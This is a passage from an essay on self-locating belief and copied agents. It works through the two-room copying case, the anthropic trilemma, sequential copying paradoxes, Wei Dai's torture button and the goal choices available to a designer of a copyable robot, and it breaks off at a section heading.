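# Self-Locating Belief and Copied Agents: Prediction and Design Without Appeal to Subjective Experience

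## Copies, self-locating belief and the three questions

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. "The meeting starts at noon" describes the world, while "it is noon now" places the speaker in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), the modern debate took shape in 1979, when the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis each argued that standard theories of belief could not account for such cases. The subject has since spread into decision theory, probability theory and parts of physics. Hard cases are rare in everyday life, because people can usually look at a clock or a street sign, but copying creates many of them. An agent with a duplicate may know everything about the world and still not know which of the two it is.

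### The two-room case

An operator pauses a running program, copies its code and all its memory onto a second, identical machine, and restarts both. The original machine is in Room 1 and the new one is in Room 2. The operator told the program all this before the pause, including which machine would be in which room, so both programs have an accurate record of the procedure in memory. Neither has a record of which room it is in. The rooms look and sound the same to the machines' sensors, and both programs receive the same request to print the number of the room they are in.

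If the program is deterministic, so that the same state and input always give the same output, an outside observer who has its code and memory can work out what happens next. The observer traces the code, finds that it prints "1", and makes a two-row table that completely predicts the outputs: the program in Room 1 prints "1" and is right, and the program in Room 2 prints "1" and is wrong.

If the operator also puts that table into the program's memory before the pause, and the program still prints "1", then both copies have all the information the observer has, but neither can determine which row is its own.

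Adlam (2024) explains in *Against Self-Location* why the observer doesn't know anything that the two programs don't. From outside, the only way to single out one of the programs is by its location, and it is trivially true that the program in Room 1 is in Room 1. The observer therefore has no uncertainty that matches the programs'. Each program lacks the answer to "Am I in Room 1?", which uses the word "I" and can only come up from the program's own position.

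Most uncertainty about one's location is of an ordinary kind that Adlam calls superficially self-locating. In Adlam's example, someone wakes without an alarm and doesn't know the time. A physical process, sleep, determined when they woke, and an outsider with the same information could assign the same probabilities to the possible hours. Adlam reserves the word "pure" for cases where the candidates all exist side by side in one world and no process determines which of them one is.

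Small changes would turn the two-room case from pure to superficial. If the operator had tossed a coin to decide which machine went where and kept the result secret, everyone would be unsure of an ordinary fact about the machines. A fan humming in only one of the rooms would have a similar effect if nobody had told the program which room had the fan. The program that heard the hum could then ask whether the room with the fan was Room 1, and so could an observer. Adlam makes this point with two copies of a person whose hair is dyed different colours, one of whom wakes with sore eyes from the dye. To keep the case pure, the story fixes the machines' positions in advance and gives both programs the same input.

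### Terms

A *copy* is an agent with the same program and stored state as another at the moment of copying. The original counts as one of the copies unless there is a reason to single it out, so the two-room case has two copies. They remain alike only while they receive the same inputs. Once one of them reads a room number, their memories differ.

An *indexical* is a word whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* lists "I", "here" and "today" among its standard examples. If both copies print "I am in Room 1", "I" refers to a different copy on each screen, and one of the two identical sentences is false.

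A *possible world* is a complete way things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes it as a single, all-encompassing situation. The world in which a power cut stops the second machine from starting is a different possible world from the one in the story. The two copies live in the same world, and they may know exactly which world that is. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds. On that definition, copies who know which world they live in know every true proposition. They are like Lewis's two gods, who know every true proposition about their world but don't know which god they are.

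To represent what the copies are missing, philosophers use a *centred world*, which is a possible world together with a marked individual and time in it. Call the world of the story *w* and the moment after the restart *t*. The copies are then undecided between two centred worlds:

(*w*, *t*, the copy in Room 1) and (*w*, *t*, the copy in Room 2).

The first two entries are the same, and only the marked individual differs. Each copy is often compared to someone who has a complete map without a "you are here" arrow.

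A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A copy might have credence 0.5 that it is in Room 1. This is a *pure self-locating credence* because both candidates belong to the same possible world *w*. A fact about *w* could change it only if the copy already had some way to connect that fact with itself.

*Expected value* is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose each copy may buy a ticket that costs 4 points and pays 10 if the buyer is in Room 1. If a copy counts only its own points and has credence *p* that it is in Room 1, buying has an expected value of 10*p* − 4. This is +1 at a credence of 0.5, so the copy should buy, and −1 at a credence of 0.3, so it should refuse.

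A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or the probability of each action, for each possible observation. "Buy if no room number is visible, and refuse if the number is 2" is a policy. Both copies follow this policy and see no number, so both buy. The copy in Room 1 gains 6 points and the copy in Room 2 loses 4, for a total of +2. An observer can calculate this total without assigning any copy a credence about where it is.

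The last term is *anticipation*, which means expecting to have a certain experience oneself, rather than predicting that someone will have it. Suppose the operator announces before the pause that each copy will eventually see its room number. The program can then predict with certainty that one copy will see a "1" and another a "2". This doesn't settle whether the program should anticipate seeing the "1", the "2" or both, and that question may not have an answer.

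### Leaving experience out

"Without appeal to subjective experience" is a restriction on vocabulary. An account that follows it describes each copy by its program, memory, inputs and outputs, and leaves open whether the copies are conscious. Readers who disagree about this can therefore all use the observer's table.

An account that leaves experience out has to give the right results whatever the truth about consciousness turns out to be. This is a more modest claim than denying that experience exists, which is a large thesis in the philosophy of mind and needs its own defense. The account can still fail, and it is more likely to fail for advice than for prediction. Suppose the operator is about to damage the machine in Room 2. Nobody needs to mention pain to predict what the two machines will print. But if the damage would hurt, the pain is presumably a reason to stop, and a description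 confined to inputs and outputs does not contain that reason. One can include a damage reading in the program's goal, but someone still has to decide that the reading matters.

The restriction also applies to words such as "knows" and "believes", which the two-room case has used freely. Under it, a copy knows its room number if its memory holds an entry that the program uses to choose the outputs suited to that room. The entry "the copy in Room 1 should open the left-hand door" is not enough, because both copies have it and it doesn't lead either of them to act. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry gives a similar role to what he calls locating beliefs. They explain action, as when a shopper following a trail of spilt sugar stops because he realises that the torn sack is his own.

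Credences can be read in a similar way. Titelbaum notes that Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, took his view of what it is to have a credence from the behaviourist psychology of his time. Adlam relies on later results, called representation theorems, which show that a rational agent's choices under uncertainty can be modelled as if the agent were maximising expected value with some set of credences. If a copy that counts only its own points buys the ticket at a price of 4 and would refuse it at 6, it acts as though its credence in Room 1 lay between 0.4 and 0.6. Adlam acknowledges that showing an agent ought to act as if it had a certain credence is not quite showing that it ought to have that credence. This gap may not matter much for describing a program, but it does matter to anyone who thinks that a belief can be correct or mistaken apart from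 what the believer does with it.

### Three questions

The two-room case raises three questions:

1. Can predictions of behaviour do all the work? Given the output of every copy for every input, is there anything left for a theory of copied agents to supply, such as what a copy ought to believe about its location or what the program ought to anticipate before the pause?
2. Does "I am copy N of M" need special metaphysics? When a copy prints this and it is true, does its truth depend on some fact over and above the ordinary facts about which machine is where?
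3. How should a designer specify an agent that others may copy? What goal and what decision rule should go into the program, given that "my points" no longer picks out a single total once there are two copies?

These are easy to confuse. Showing that "I am copy 1 of 2" reports nothing strange doesn't show that prediction is all there is to do. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) illustrates this. It concerns the view that a quantum measurement splits the universe into branches, with a copy of the experimenter in each. Its experimenter, Alice, knows the wave function, which on this view completely describes the universe, but between the split and her first look at the result she doesn't know which copy she is. The paper adds no fact to the universe to account for this, but it does hold that her credences are subject to rational constraints.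 It reports that many different proposals agree on one constraint, a rule of indifference for copies whose internal states are exactly alike: the credence that some hypothesis is true of oneself should match the share of the copies of which it is true. Applied to the two rooms, the rule gives a credence of 0.5.

In the two-room case, one program might be built to act on a credence of 0.5 and another on a credence of 0.3. An observer with the code can predict, with equal ease and accuracy, that both copies of the first program will buy the ticket at 4 points and both copies of the second will refuse it. Anyone who accepts the rule of indifference will also judge that the second program has made a mistake, but that judgment is not part of any prediction of its output. So a person can hold that "I am in Room 1" needs no special metaphysics and still deny that predictions of behaviour fully account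 for self-locating belief.

Adlam starts from much the same picture of the facts: there are physical facts about each copy, but no further physical fact about which copy one is. Yet Adlam concludes that nothing rationally constrains a pure self-locating credence except, possibly, consistency with the laws of probability. On that view, 0.3 would be as acceptable as 0.5. The two sides disagree about which credences a believer can rationally hold. Neither needs to add anything to the observer's table, and listing the facts in the world won't settle the disagreement.

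The opposite combination is odder but coherent. Someone might believe that one of the two copies really is the program that ran before the pause, in a sense that no inspection of the machines could reveal, and still accept that this makes no difference to what either copy prints. On this view, behavioural prediction would cover everything the copies do but leave out a fact about which one is the earlier program.

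The design question is also separate, and it already has a small technical literature. *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, a conference paper, considers what an AI with unlimited computing power might choose if it could copy its software and memory to new hardware. It begins by setting aside the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which a single agent learns to act to collect reward, arguing that this model is inadequate for exploring the choice.

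Suppose a copy has learned that it is in Room 1 and can give up 3 points so that the copy in Room 2 receives 5. If its goal counts only its own points, it refuses. If its goal counts the total for both copies, it accepts, because the total rises by 2. The copy has no uncertainty left about its location, and an observer who has read its goal can predict its choice, but the designer still has to decide which goal to write.

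## Anticipated experience when a mind is copied

A person about to be copied, like the program in the two-room case, would probably ask which room number they themselves would see. A common answer is 50% for each, as though copying were a coin toss. This answer leads to strange results when copies merge again or when someone makes them one after another, though it seems harmless with two copies.

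### The lottery with a trillion winners

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the LessWrong forum, set out the problem with merging in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). In his example, a person who runs as a computer program buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The program suspends itself before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes the program. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, runs them for ten seconds while each looks at a screen announcing the win, and then merges them back into one program. Copies that have had the same inputs are still identical, so the computer can merge them by comparing them bit by bit and keeping a single result.

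If every copy carries the same weight, winning has a total weight of 10^12 × 10^−9 = 1,000 and losing has a weight of about 1. Before the draw, the person should then be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, confident of waking up to the winning screen. After the merge, one program remains, and it remembers winning. The copying and merging do not change how often the lottery pays out.

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) derives this weighting from two assumptions about an agent called Freya. The first is the rule of indifference between identical copies. The second is that telling Freya which of several copies she is doesn't change her predictions about what she will see next. Suppose a random process produces outcome *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and that outcome leads to *m*ᵢ copies of her. If the process is run separately on each of a very large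 number *N* of Freyas, about *Np*ᵢ of them get outcome *i*, which makes about *m*ᵢ*Np*ᵢ copies who see it. By indifference, each Freya should expect outcome *i* with a probability proportional to *m*ᵢ*p*ᵢ. By the second assumption, telling her which one she is doesn't change this probability, so the formula also applies when there was only one Freya to begin with. Anyone who rejects the 99.9% has to reject one of these assumptions or find something in the merge that cancels the effect.

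Yudkowsky describes five responses but isn't satisfied with any of them. The simplest is to accept the result. People with enough spare computing power could then steer their futures into winning branches, though everyone else would see them lose as often as before.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to him that the person should anticipate having won five seconds after waking, when the trillion copies are running, but having lost fifteen seconds after waking, when they have merged. This conflicts with the ordinary rules of probability. Someone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, and someone who has lost will still have lost, so

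P(win at 15) = 1 × P(win at 5) + 0 × P(loss at 5) = P(win at 5).

Bostrom's answer puts about one in a billion on the left and 99.9% on the right.

One can also deny that anybody has a personal future to anticipate. Yudkowsky and the singer Britney Spears will both exist five seconds from now, but on this view the present Yudkowsky cannot meaningfully anticipate being one rather than the other. This avoids the lottery problem, but it also makes selfishness incoherent as a goal. Yudkowsky doubts that believing somebody else would hit the ground could lead a truly selfish person to jump off a cliff.

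Another response is that a trillion identical copies have no more weight than one. Yudkowsky sees two difficulties with this. First, a large enough universe contains every possible experience at least once, including those of Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance out of random matter. If the number of copies made no difference, nobody could dismiss these observers for being rare. Second, the lottery scheme would still work if the computer showed each copy a slightly different scene, made it forget the difference, and then merged all the copies.

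Finally, Yudkowsky observes that quantum mechanics avoids the problem. Each quantum branch has a weight, called its measure, and splitting a branch divides its measure without adding to it. A trillion quantum copies therefore have the same total measure as the branch they came from, before and after merging. He doesn't know how to write a similar rule for computers, where an operator can add processors.

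In *Eliezer's Anthropic Trilemma*, Katja Grace objects to counting the copies at all. Suppose someone knows they will remain the one person in red underpants while an operator makes many copies in green ones. Extra green copies shouldn't make that person more confident of being in a world with many of them. Someone who counted other people's experiences this way would also have to become much more confident of waking up as Britney Spears. Her argument rules out the 99.9% figure for anyone entitled to think that exactly one of the later copies is theirs. Nothing in Yudkowsky's lottery corresponds to the red underpants, so it's unclear who is entitled to think that.

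### Ninety-nine copies

In March 2010, LessWrong user rwallace presented a version of the problem without the merge, in a post subtitled *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma*. The story takes place in a society that allows up to a hundred instances of a person but leaves all the property with the original. A customer, whom the commenters call Joe, orders 99 copies. A machine makes them one at a time, always from the original, and each copy learns its number before the next is made.

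If each step is an even split, Joe has a 1/2 chance of becoming copy 1 and a 1/2 chance of still being the original. The next step halves that second chance, so he has a 1/4 chance of becoming copy 2. After 99 steps, his chance of still being the original is 0.5^99, or about 1.6 × 10^−30. The company also has a prototype that makes all 99 copies at once. With that machine, an even split among the hundred people gives him a 1/100 chance of still being the original.

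| Joe's chance of waking as | One at a time | All at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy 1 | 1/2 | 1/100 |
| Copy 2 | 1/4 | 1/100 |
| Copy 99 | about 1.6 × 10^−30 | 1/100 |
| The original | about 1.6 × 10^−30 | 1/100 |

Both machines leave one original and copies numbered from 1 to 99, yet the prototype improves Joe's chance of keeping his property by a factor of about 6 × 10^27. He pays extra for it and turns out to be the original. A friend then points out that the prototype takes nearly three milliseconds per copy, so it is just a faster version of the cheap machine. If three seconds between copies is long enough for separate splits and three milliseconds isn't, the odds have to change enormously at some interval in between, and nothing in the machine determines which one.

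The argument from here to rwallace's conclusion has five premises:

1. If anticipation tracks a fundamental feature of the world, Joe's chance of waking as the original has a correct value.
2. Copying one person once gives each of the two successors a half, and the chances at successive steps multiply. This gives 0.5^99 for the cheap machine.
3. Making all the copies at once gives 1/100.
4. Both methods produce the same people, and a faster machine can make the difference in timing as small as one likes.
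5. A fundamental fact about Joe's future wouldn't change by a factor of 10^27 because of such a small difference.

So anticipation isn't fundamental, but that is no reason to stop using it. In rwallace's view, it works well in the situations it evolved for, but elsewhere the question of what to anticipate has no unique answer, as may be true of whether a virus is alive. His test is whether any well-defined question remains open. The lottery scheme, for example, fails because the ticket still wins in only a tiny share of branches, and "winning the lottery" has no other well-defined meaning.

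The premises can't all be true if anticipation is fundamental, but one could keep anticipation and reject another premise. Several commenters objected to multiplying the probabilities across steps. After two steps there are three people, and multiplying assigns the original a probability of 1/4, while counting each person equally assigns 1/3. Counting everyone equally at the end gives 1/100 for both machines, which removes the discrepancy.

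If each final person is to have an equal chance, what Joe should anticipate from the first copying depends on copies that don't exist yet. Suppose the original is copied twice, with an even split at the second step. For the original to end up with a 1/3 chance, Joe must have had a 2/3 chance of coming out of the first step as the original. If he orders 99 copies, that 2/3 rises to 99/100, because 99 of the final hundred people descend from whoever is the original after the first step. If he cancels the order after one copy, it falls to 1/2. Joe could therefore steer his future by changing how many copies are made later, as the lottery player does.

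A reply under *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma* rejects the multiplication for a different reason. It lists what each person expects at each stage. After one copying, the original and copy 1 each give 50% to hearing that they are the copy. After the next, the original and copy 2 each give 50% to hearing "you are copy 2", while copy 1, who already knows its number, gives this 0. These expectations belong to different people at different times, so multiplying copy 1's 50% by copy 2's gives 0.25, which isn't the probability of anything. That seems right, but the list doesn't include the probability that Joe himself will turn out to be copy 2. Before the copying, he is certain that there will be an original and a copy with each number. The reply avoids the paradox by leaving out the probability that caused it, which is close to what rwallace recommends.

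Another commenter denied that Joe could wake up as a copy, because personal identity depends on continuity of substance. On this view, the original stays the original on either machine, and the copies are new people with false memories. *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* (Otsuka, 2017) defends the related position that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of someone produced by fission but not those of a replica. Requiring continuity of substance settles Joe's case, since his copies are replicas. It doesn't settle which half is the original when a brain splits down the middle, since both halves continue the old substance equally. It also gives little guidance about software, which can pause on one machine and resume on another.

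### Preferences that depend on anticipation

If anticipation isn't fundamental, perhaps people could stop relying on it when they make decisions. A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* explained why that would be difficult. The commenter favoured updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy without using anticipation. But much of what people want is to have or avoid certain experiences, and they would need to restate these wants before they could adopt the theory. For example, someone facing torture in an hour would need to work out whether their wish to avoid it gives them a reason to spend that hour making copies of themselves who will escape it.

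If there are 99 such copies and the person splits their anticipation evenly among all 100 people, their anticipation of torture falls from 100% to 1%. An outside observer still predicts that one person will suffer as much as before. The copies helped if the person wanted a low chance of experiencing torture, but not if they wanted nobody to experience it. People who can't be copied rarely have to choose between these goals when the torture is their own. The commenter considered settling such cases by asking which preference evolution would favour, but the answer depends on which part of reality one considers and how one defines evolutionary success. Twelve years later, the commenter knew of no significant progress.

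More generally, according to a comment under rwallace's post, human minds encode a large part of their preferences as preferences about their own future experience. The preference "I want to avoid pain next week" works well as long as next week contains exactly one candidate for "I". Copying creates several candidates with the same kind of preference, so each copy starts to favour itself over the others, which the person had no reason to want before being copied. Wei Dai's torture button, which lets one copy accept torture to spare another a longer ordeal, relies on this change. On this view, copying drastically alters the subject's values, but people usually discuss such thought experiments as though that were a minor detail.

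Neither commenter offers psychological evidence, so the claim about how minds encode preferences is a conjecture. It would explain why Joe cares so much about his odds when he already knows everything that will happen. If it is correct, the problem is limited to humans and agents with similar preferences. A program whose goal is to keep the machines in Room 1 and Room 2 undamaged does not need to translate "my future experience" into other terms.

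### Defences of anticipation

In quantum mechanics, some philosophers have defended anticipation because they need it to make sense of probability in a branching universe. *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability* describes a case much like Joe's, in which a person divides into two and the first to wake becomes the legal heir. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* sets out Simon Saunders's argument by elimination about what such a person should expect beforehand. The person could expect nothing, both futures, or just one of them. Expecting nothing is implausible because, as *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* argues, either successor alone would count as survival, so having two can hardly amount to death. Saunders rejects "both" because the successors don't share a mind and see different things. He concludes that the person should expect one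 future without knowing which.

The elimination is too quick, because the person might still expect each experience separately even though nobody will have both together. Some LessWrong commenters hold this view and put the chance of waking as the original and the chance of waking as the copy at 100% each. The argument also doesn't supply any probabilities. Quantum measure can provide them for branches, but Joe has nothing comparable for choosing between 0.5^99 and 1/100.

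In the post *Iterated Sleeping Beauty and Copied Minds*, LucidFox keeps the idea of anticipation but concedes that it sometimes breaks down. If an indestructible machine restored one copy of a person from a backup every 200 years, forever, each awakening would seem equally likely, but infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. LucidFox concludes that this sort of probability makes sense only when the chances of the procedure continuing past each stage have a finite sum. The post still gives a 1/2 chance each to continuing as the original and continuing as the copy, "whatever that means". LucidFox argues that abandoning anticipation would be like abandoning the Born probabilities, which quantum theory assigns to measurement results, just because one has come to believe in many worlds.

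That comparison is too favorable to anticipation, because physicists can test the Born probabilities against the frequencies in a long series of measurements, while the frequencies with copies depend on what one counts. A commenter on the post shows this with a hundred numbered copies. The chance that some copy will do what only copy 42 can do is 1. But a copy that doesn't know its number should pay $1 for a bet that returns $100 if it is number 42, which implies a probability of 1/100. Both figures are useful, and neither is the chance that the person before copying will become copy 42.

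*Self to Self* (Velleman, 1996) argues that anticipating an experience can be like imagining being someone else. Someone who imagines being Napoleon pictures Austerlitz through Napoleon's eyes, and nothing in the picture concerns the person imagining it. Similarly, a patient anticipating an operation can picture the recovery room as the person who wakes there will see it, without claiming to be that person.

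According to Velleman, anticipation differs from imagination because it has a causal link to the future. Someone who forms an intention doesn't need to specify who will carry it out, because the intention goes into memory and "me" refers to whoever finds it there when the time comes to act. Similarly, someone who anticipates a pain can picture it as it will feel to a person who has already expected it, and so begins to brace for it.

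Suppose that surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a different body. Tomorrow two people will remember today's thoughts, so "whoever remembers this" no longer picks out a single point of view. To picture tomorrow, the person has to choose one of the two, and is then only imagining being someone, as one might imagine being Napoleon. Velleman concludes that fission would leave a person without any real future selves, and he is inclined to call this a loss even though both successors would carry on the person's plans. Both successors can still remember the earlier life as their own, so the loss affects only looking ahead.

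This account gives Joe neither 0.5^99 nor 1/100, because he can't anticipate being any of the hundred people in the required way. Velleman defends the importance of anticipation but agrees with rwallace that it fails when people are copied. He also argues that someone facing fission could no longer simply plan to act, and would have to plan for a particular successor to act. This is less convincing for programs, because an instruction such as "print the number on the wall" doesn't have to name anyone. Two copies can both find the instruction in memory and carry it out correctly.

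Other philosophers see less of a loss in fission. *Replication Ethics* (2017) reports Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is all that matters and that there is no further fact about identity. On this view, having two continuous successors is nothing like having none, and Parfit allows that there may even be reasons to prefer fission to ordinary survival. Weber argues in a 2024 manuscript that one can anticipate someone else's experiences, provided one believes they are "phenomenologically downstream" from one's own. This condition alone doesn't rule out anticipating the experiences of more than one successor.

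Rob Bensinger makes a stronger claim for anticipation, which he treats as something that can be accurate or inaccurate. Writing in 2024 about people who upload their minds to computers, he says they should anticipate the upload's experiences in the same sense that they should anticipate the sun rising tomorrow.

One commenter replied with the example of a student whose physics and chemistry exams clash. The school copies the student's brain the week before, so that the original can sit physics and the copy can sit chemistry. The student should revise for both, since both successors will have learned whatever the student learns before the copying. Once that is settled, it is hard to say what the further question "Which exam should the student anticipate?" means.

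Another commenter divided the student's anticipation of doing well in chemistry into three parts: a prediction that someone will do well, a claim that this person will be "me", and empathy with that person. The prediction can be accurate. The claim depends partly on how people use the word "me". Empathy can't be accurate or inaccurate, though it may or may not fit with the rest of what the student cares about. Holden Karnofsky's attitude in *what counts as death* fits this analysis. He would consider himself to be all of his copies, in the sense that he cares about them as he normally cares about his future selves, and none of them, in the sense that he isn't his future selves either.

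The sunrise example doesn't settle the matter in Bensinger's favour, because someone who doesn't count tomorrow's observer as "me" can predict the sunrise just as well. Similarly, a student who anticipates only the physics exam and a student who anticipates both physics and chemistry can agree about who will sit in which room and what each will write, so watching the exams won't reveal whether either student is mistaken. The difference is more likely to affect how they prepare, because the student who anticipates only physics may not revise chemistry.

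## Predicting a copied robot from its program

A commenter on rwallace's March 2010 post doubted that the puzzle about anticipation had anything to do with experience. To show why, the commenter replaced the person with a robot that reasons by the rules of probability, like the imaginary one the physicist E. T. Jaynes used to explain probability theory. We can work out what such a robot will do without deciding whether it feels anything, and the commenter argued that this remains true after someone copies it.

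### Two registers in place of one

The robot can recognise whether various statements about the world, such as "the door is open", are true. The commenter calls these statements predicates. The robot assigns probabilities to the predicates it can't yet check. It also has a register, H, a number in its memory that goes up or down as particular predicates come true. Whenever the robot has a choice, it takes the action that gives H the highest expected value. Suppose H is 20, and opening a door will either add 6 or subtract 4, with equal probability. Opening the door gives H an expected value of 21, so the robot opens it.

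Copying the robot copies everything in its memory, including H. There are then two registers, both at 20, and later events can raise one and lower the other. The designer wrote "maximise the expected value of H" when there was only one such number, and the instruction doesn't specify what to do with two. The commenter suggests that the robot could look only at the register of the copy that is deciding, or could combine the registers by adding or averaging them. This gives three possible goals:

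- The *own-copy objective* counts only the register of the copy that is deciding.
- The *total objective* counts the sum of the registers of all copies descended from the deciding state.
- The *average objective* counts the mean of those registers.

If copying never comes up, all three give the same number, and nobody could tell from the robot's behaviour which one the designer had chosen.

### The torture button

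Wei Dai proposed a test case in the same thread. An operator copies a person once and randomly labels the two resulting people A and B. The operator then gives A a button. If A pushes it, the operator tortures A; otherwise, the operator tortures B for longer.

Dai gives no numbers. For illustration, suppose the subject is the robot, both registers start at 0, and the shorter torture subtracts 10 points and the longer one 15. Copy A has read its label and knows it has the button.

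| Goal | A pushes | A refuses | A's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own-copy | −10 | 0 | Refuse |
| Total | −10 | −15 | Push |
| Average | −5 | −7.5 | Push |

With the own-copy objective, the robot does what Dai expects a human copy would do, whatever arguments the human copy had heard. The total and average objectives agree because the number of copies is fixed at two, but they can disagree when the robot's choice affects the number of copies.

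The commenter's definition needs a small change to give these results. It counts the descendants of the state that is making the decision. Once A has the button, that state is A's, and B doesn't descend from it. Both descend from the robot as it was before the copying. Taken literally, the total objective would then cover only A's register, and A would refuse to push, although the commenter claims that a robot with this goal will push regardless of when it chooses. To make A push, the designer has to define the deciding state as the last one before the copying, so that both copies keep counting the same two registers.

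Dai meant the button as an argument against anticipation. Before the copying, a person would want whoever becomes A to push. Dai thinks A should therefore push, because refusing would be inconsistent over time. But A will experience torture only if it pushes, so anticipation gives it a reason to refuse. Dai argues that to reach the right decision, A must give the same weight to the torture of any copy, which leaves no role for what it anticipates for itself.

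Another participant objected that A's pushing wouldn't prove that A values B for B's own sake. The copies might have made a trade, each considering the other's interests in return for the same treatment. This seems right, and it means the designer could instead keep the own-copy objective and add a promise, made before the copying, that whichever copy gets the button will push it.

### The choice before the copying

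Suppose the operator asks the own-copy robot in advance whether A should push. The commenter says the value of "my register" after the copying is ill defined at this point, so the robot will make an error and be inconsistent over time. But nobody can use an ill-defined goal to predict what a robot will do. The program has to contain some rule for the case, even a bad one.

One such rule gives each successor's register a weight of one half. *The Anthropic Trilemma* describes this as the seemingly natural weighting for someone who has one successor who will see red and another who will see green. The expected values are then

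push: ½ × (−10) + ½ × 0 = −5

refuse: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−15) = −7.5.

The robot therefore wants A to push, but A will refuse. Before the copying, the robot would give up as much as 2.5 points for a device that forced A to push, and A would then want to disable the device. The two expected values are the same as under the average objective, so the own-copy robot in effect pursues the average until it learns which copy it is.

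Giving each successor half the weight may look like anticipation under another name. In Dai's case, though, the robot can get the same figures without it. The designer could instead tell the program to follow the original machine through the copying. Because the operator assigns the labels at random, the original machine has a 0.5 probability of becoming A, and an outside observer would assign the same probability. Following the new machine also gives −5 and −7.5. The choice of rule starts to matter if the operator announces in advance that the original will be A:

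| What "my register" means before the copying | Random labels: push, refuse | Original will be A: push, refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of each successor's | −5, −7.5 | −5, −7.5 |
| The original machine's | −5, −7.5 | −10, 0 |
| The new machine's | −5, −7.5 | 0, −15 |

With fixed labels, a robot that follows the original machine is consistent because it plans to refuse and does. Under the other two rules, the robot still plans for A to push, but A refuses.

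In Dai's version, the robot's preference reverses when it reads the label "A", not when it is copied. A copy that has restarted but hasn't read its label can give a credence of 0.5 to being A, and it will still calculate −5 for pushing and −7.5 for refusing. Dai later wrote similarly in the thread that the apparent change in values seemed to come from updating on information and not from copying.

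Another commenter described a case without copying. Someone wakes with no memory of the previous day and has to choose between two boxes. The first brings a short torture now and the second brings none. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. If it expected the person to take the second box, it tortured them for a very long time the day before and then erased the memory. The person will be tempted to take the second box, although a few days earlier they would probably have paid to prevent themselves from doing so. A goal that counts only what happens from now on can therefore produce the same reversal without any copying.

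### Whether the program settles the behaviour

The commenter claims that what the robot does depends only on what "maximise the expected value of H" formally means, not on whether the robot thinks of itself as rational, has subjective anticipation or cares about consistency.

A robot's program and inputs determine its behaviour, or the probabilities of its behaviour if it uses a random number generator. But the instruction "maximise H" is only part of the program. A designer could add a routine that records each plan and carries it out even when a new calculation favours a different action. With this routine, an own-copy robot that had planned to push would push. Consistency with earlier plans would then affect the robot's behaviour because the designer had written it into the code.

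The commenter also leaves out the rule for choosing between actions. This doesn't matter for the torture button, where only A acts. Schwarz, a philosopher, discusses a button puzzle in which two people each decide whether to push. Anyone who pushes gains at least 10 euros, but if neither pushes, they each lose 1,000 euros. In one version, the other person is an atom-for-atom duplicate in an identical situation and the universe is deterministic, so each can be certain that the other will make the same choice.

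Evidential decision theory, which treats one's choice as evidence about everything else, gives an expected payoff of 10 euros for pushing and −1,000 euros for not pushing. Causal decision theory considers only what an act causes, and Schwarz finds its answer less straightforward because one person's decision is evidence of what the duplicate will do but doesn't control it. Two robots with the same own-copy goal and the same information could therefore calculate the value of pushing differently.

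Copies that share a goal still need a rule. In a mailing-list message, Dai (2002) described two copies, A and B, who choose prizes for the same subject. A chooses between a good television and a worse one, and B chooses between a stereo and a television. The value of B's television presumably depends on which television A chooses, so B can't compare its options without some expectation about what A will do. Dai concluded that the problem required game theory, even though the copies had the same preferences.

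One objection is that A has to decide what to do, and it can't do that by predicting its own choice, even though an observer can predict that A will refuse. If A tried to simulate itself, the simulated robot would face the same decision and start its own simulation, and so on without end. Giving A the observer's prediction might not help either. In the two-room case, the operator could safely store the table of outputs in memory because the program ignored it. If the program had read the table and printed the other number, no table in its memory could have been correct. The observer could still have predicted the output by keeping the table where the program couldn't read it.

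This limits which predictions one can give the robot, but it doesn't show that its program and inputs leave any behaviour undetermined. The robot also doesn't need to predict its choice in order to make it, because the choice results from comparing the values of its options. With the torture button, the own-copy robot calculates −10 for pushing and 0 for refusing, so it refuses.

Schwarz's puzzle is harder because predicting what the duplicate will do also means predicting one's own choice. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky recommends choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Both people in the puzzle carry out the same computation, so each should compare what happens if both push with what happens if neither does, and pushing is clearly better. This recommendation doesn't follow from the goal, so it still has to be programmed as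 a decision rule.

The commenter had earlier compared Dai's button to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a fortune in a large box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize behind. The comparison relied on Drescher's (2006) argument in *Good and Real* for taking only the large box. As the commenter put it, one should act for the sake of what would be the case, even if the act doesn't cause it. On this comparison, getting the button would be like playing with transparent boxes and seeing that the large one is empty.

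After working through the robot example, the commenter was less sure of the connection. This doubt may be justified, because the total-objective robot pushes only because −10 is better than −15 and pushing directly causes B to escape torture. Its choice doesn't depend on Drescher's reasoning or any other view about Newcomb's problem.

An observer who predicts the robot's behaviour by running its program may also create another copy. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson proposes that "you" are anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a perfect simulation of you is you. Simulating A's decision about the button would then add a third candidate for "I". Taken literally, the definition would also cover someone who predicts A's choice by comparing −10 with 0 on paper, which is hard to believe. But the worry about full simulations is reasonable, and a designer who uses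 the total objective has to specify whether the simulated robots' registers count.

### "Copy N of M" as a predicate

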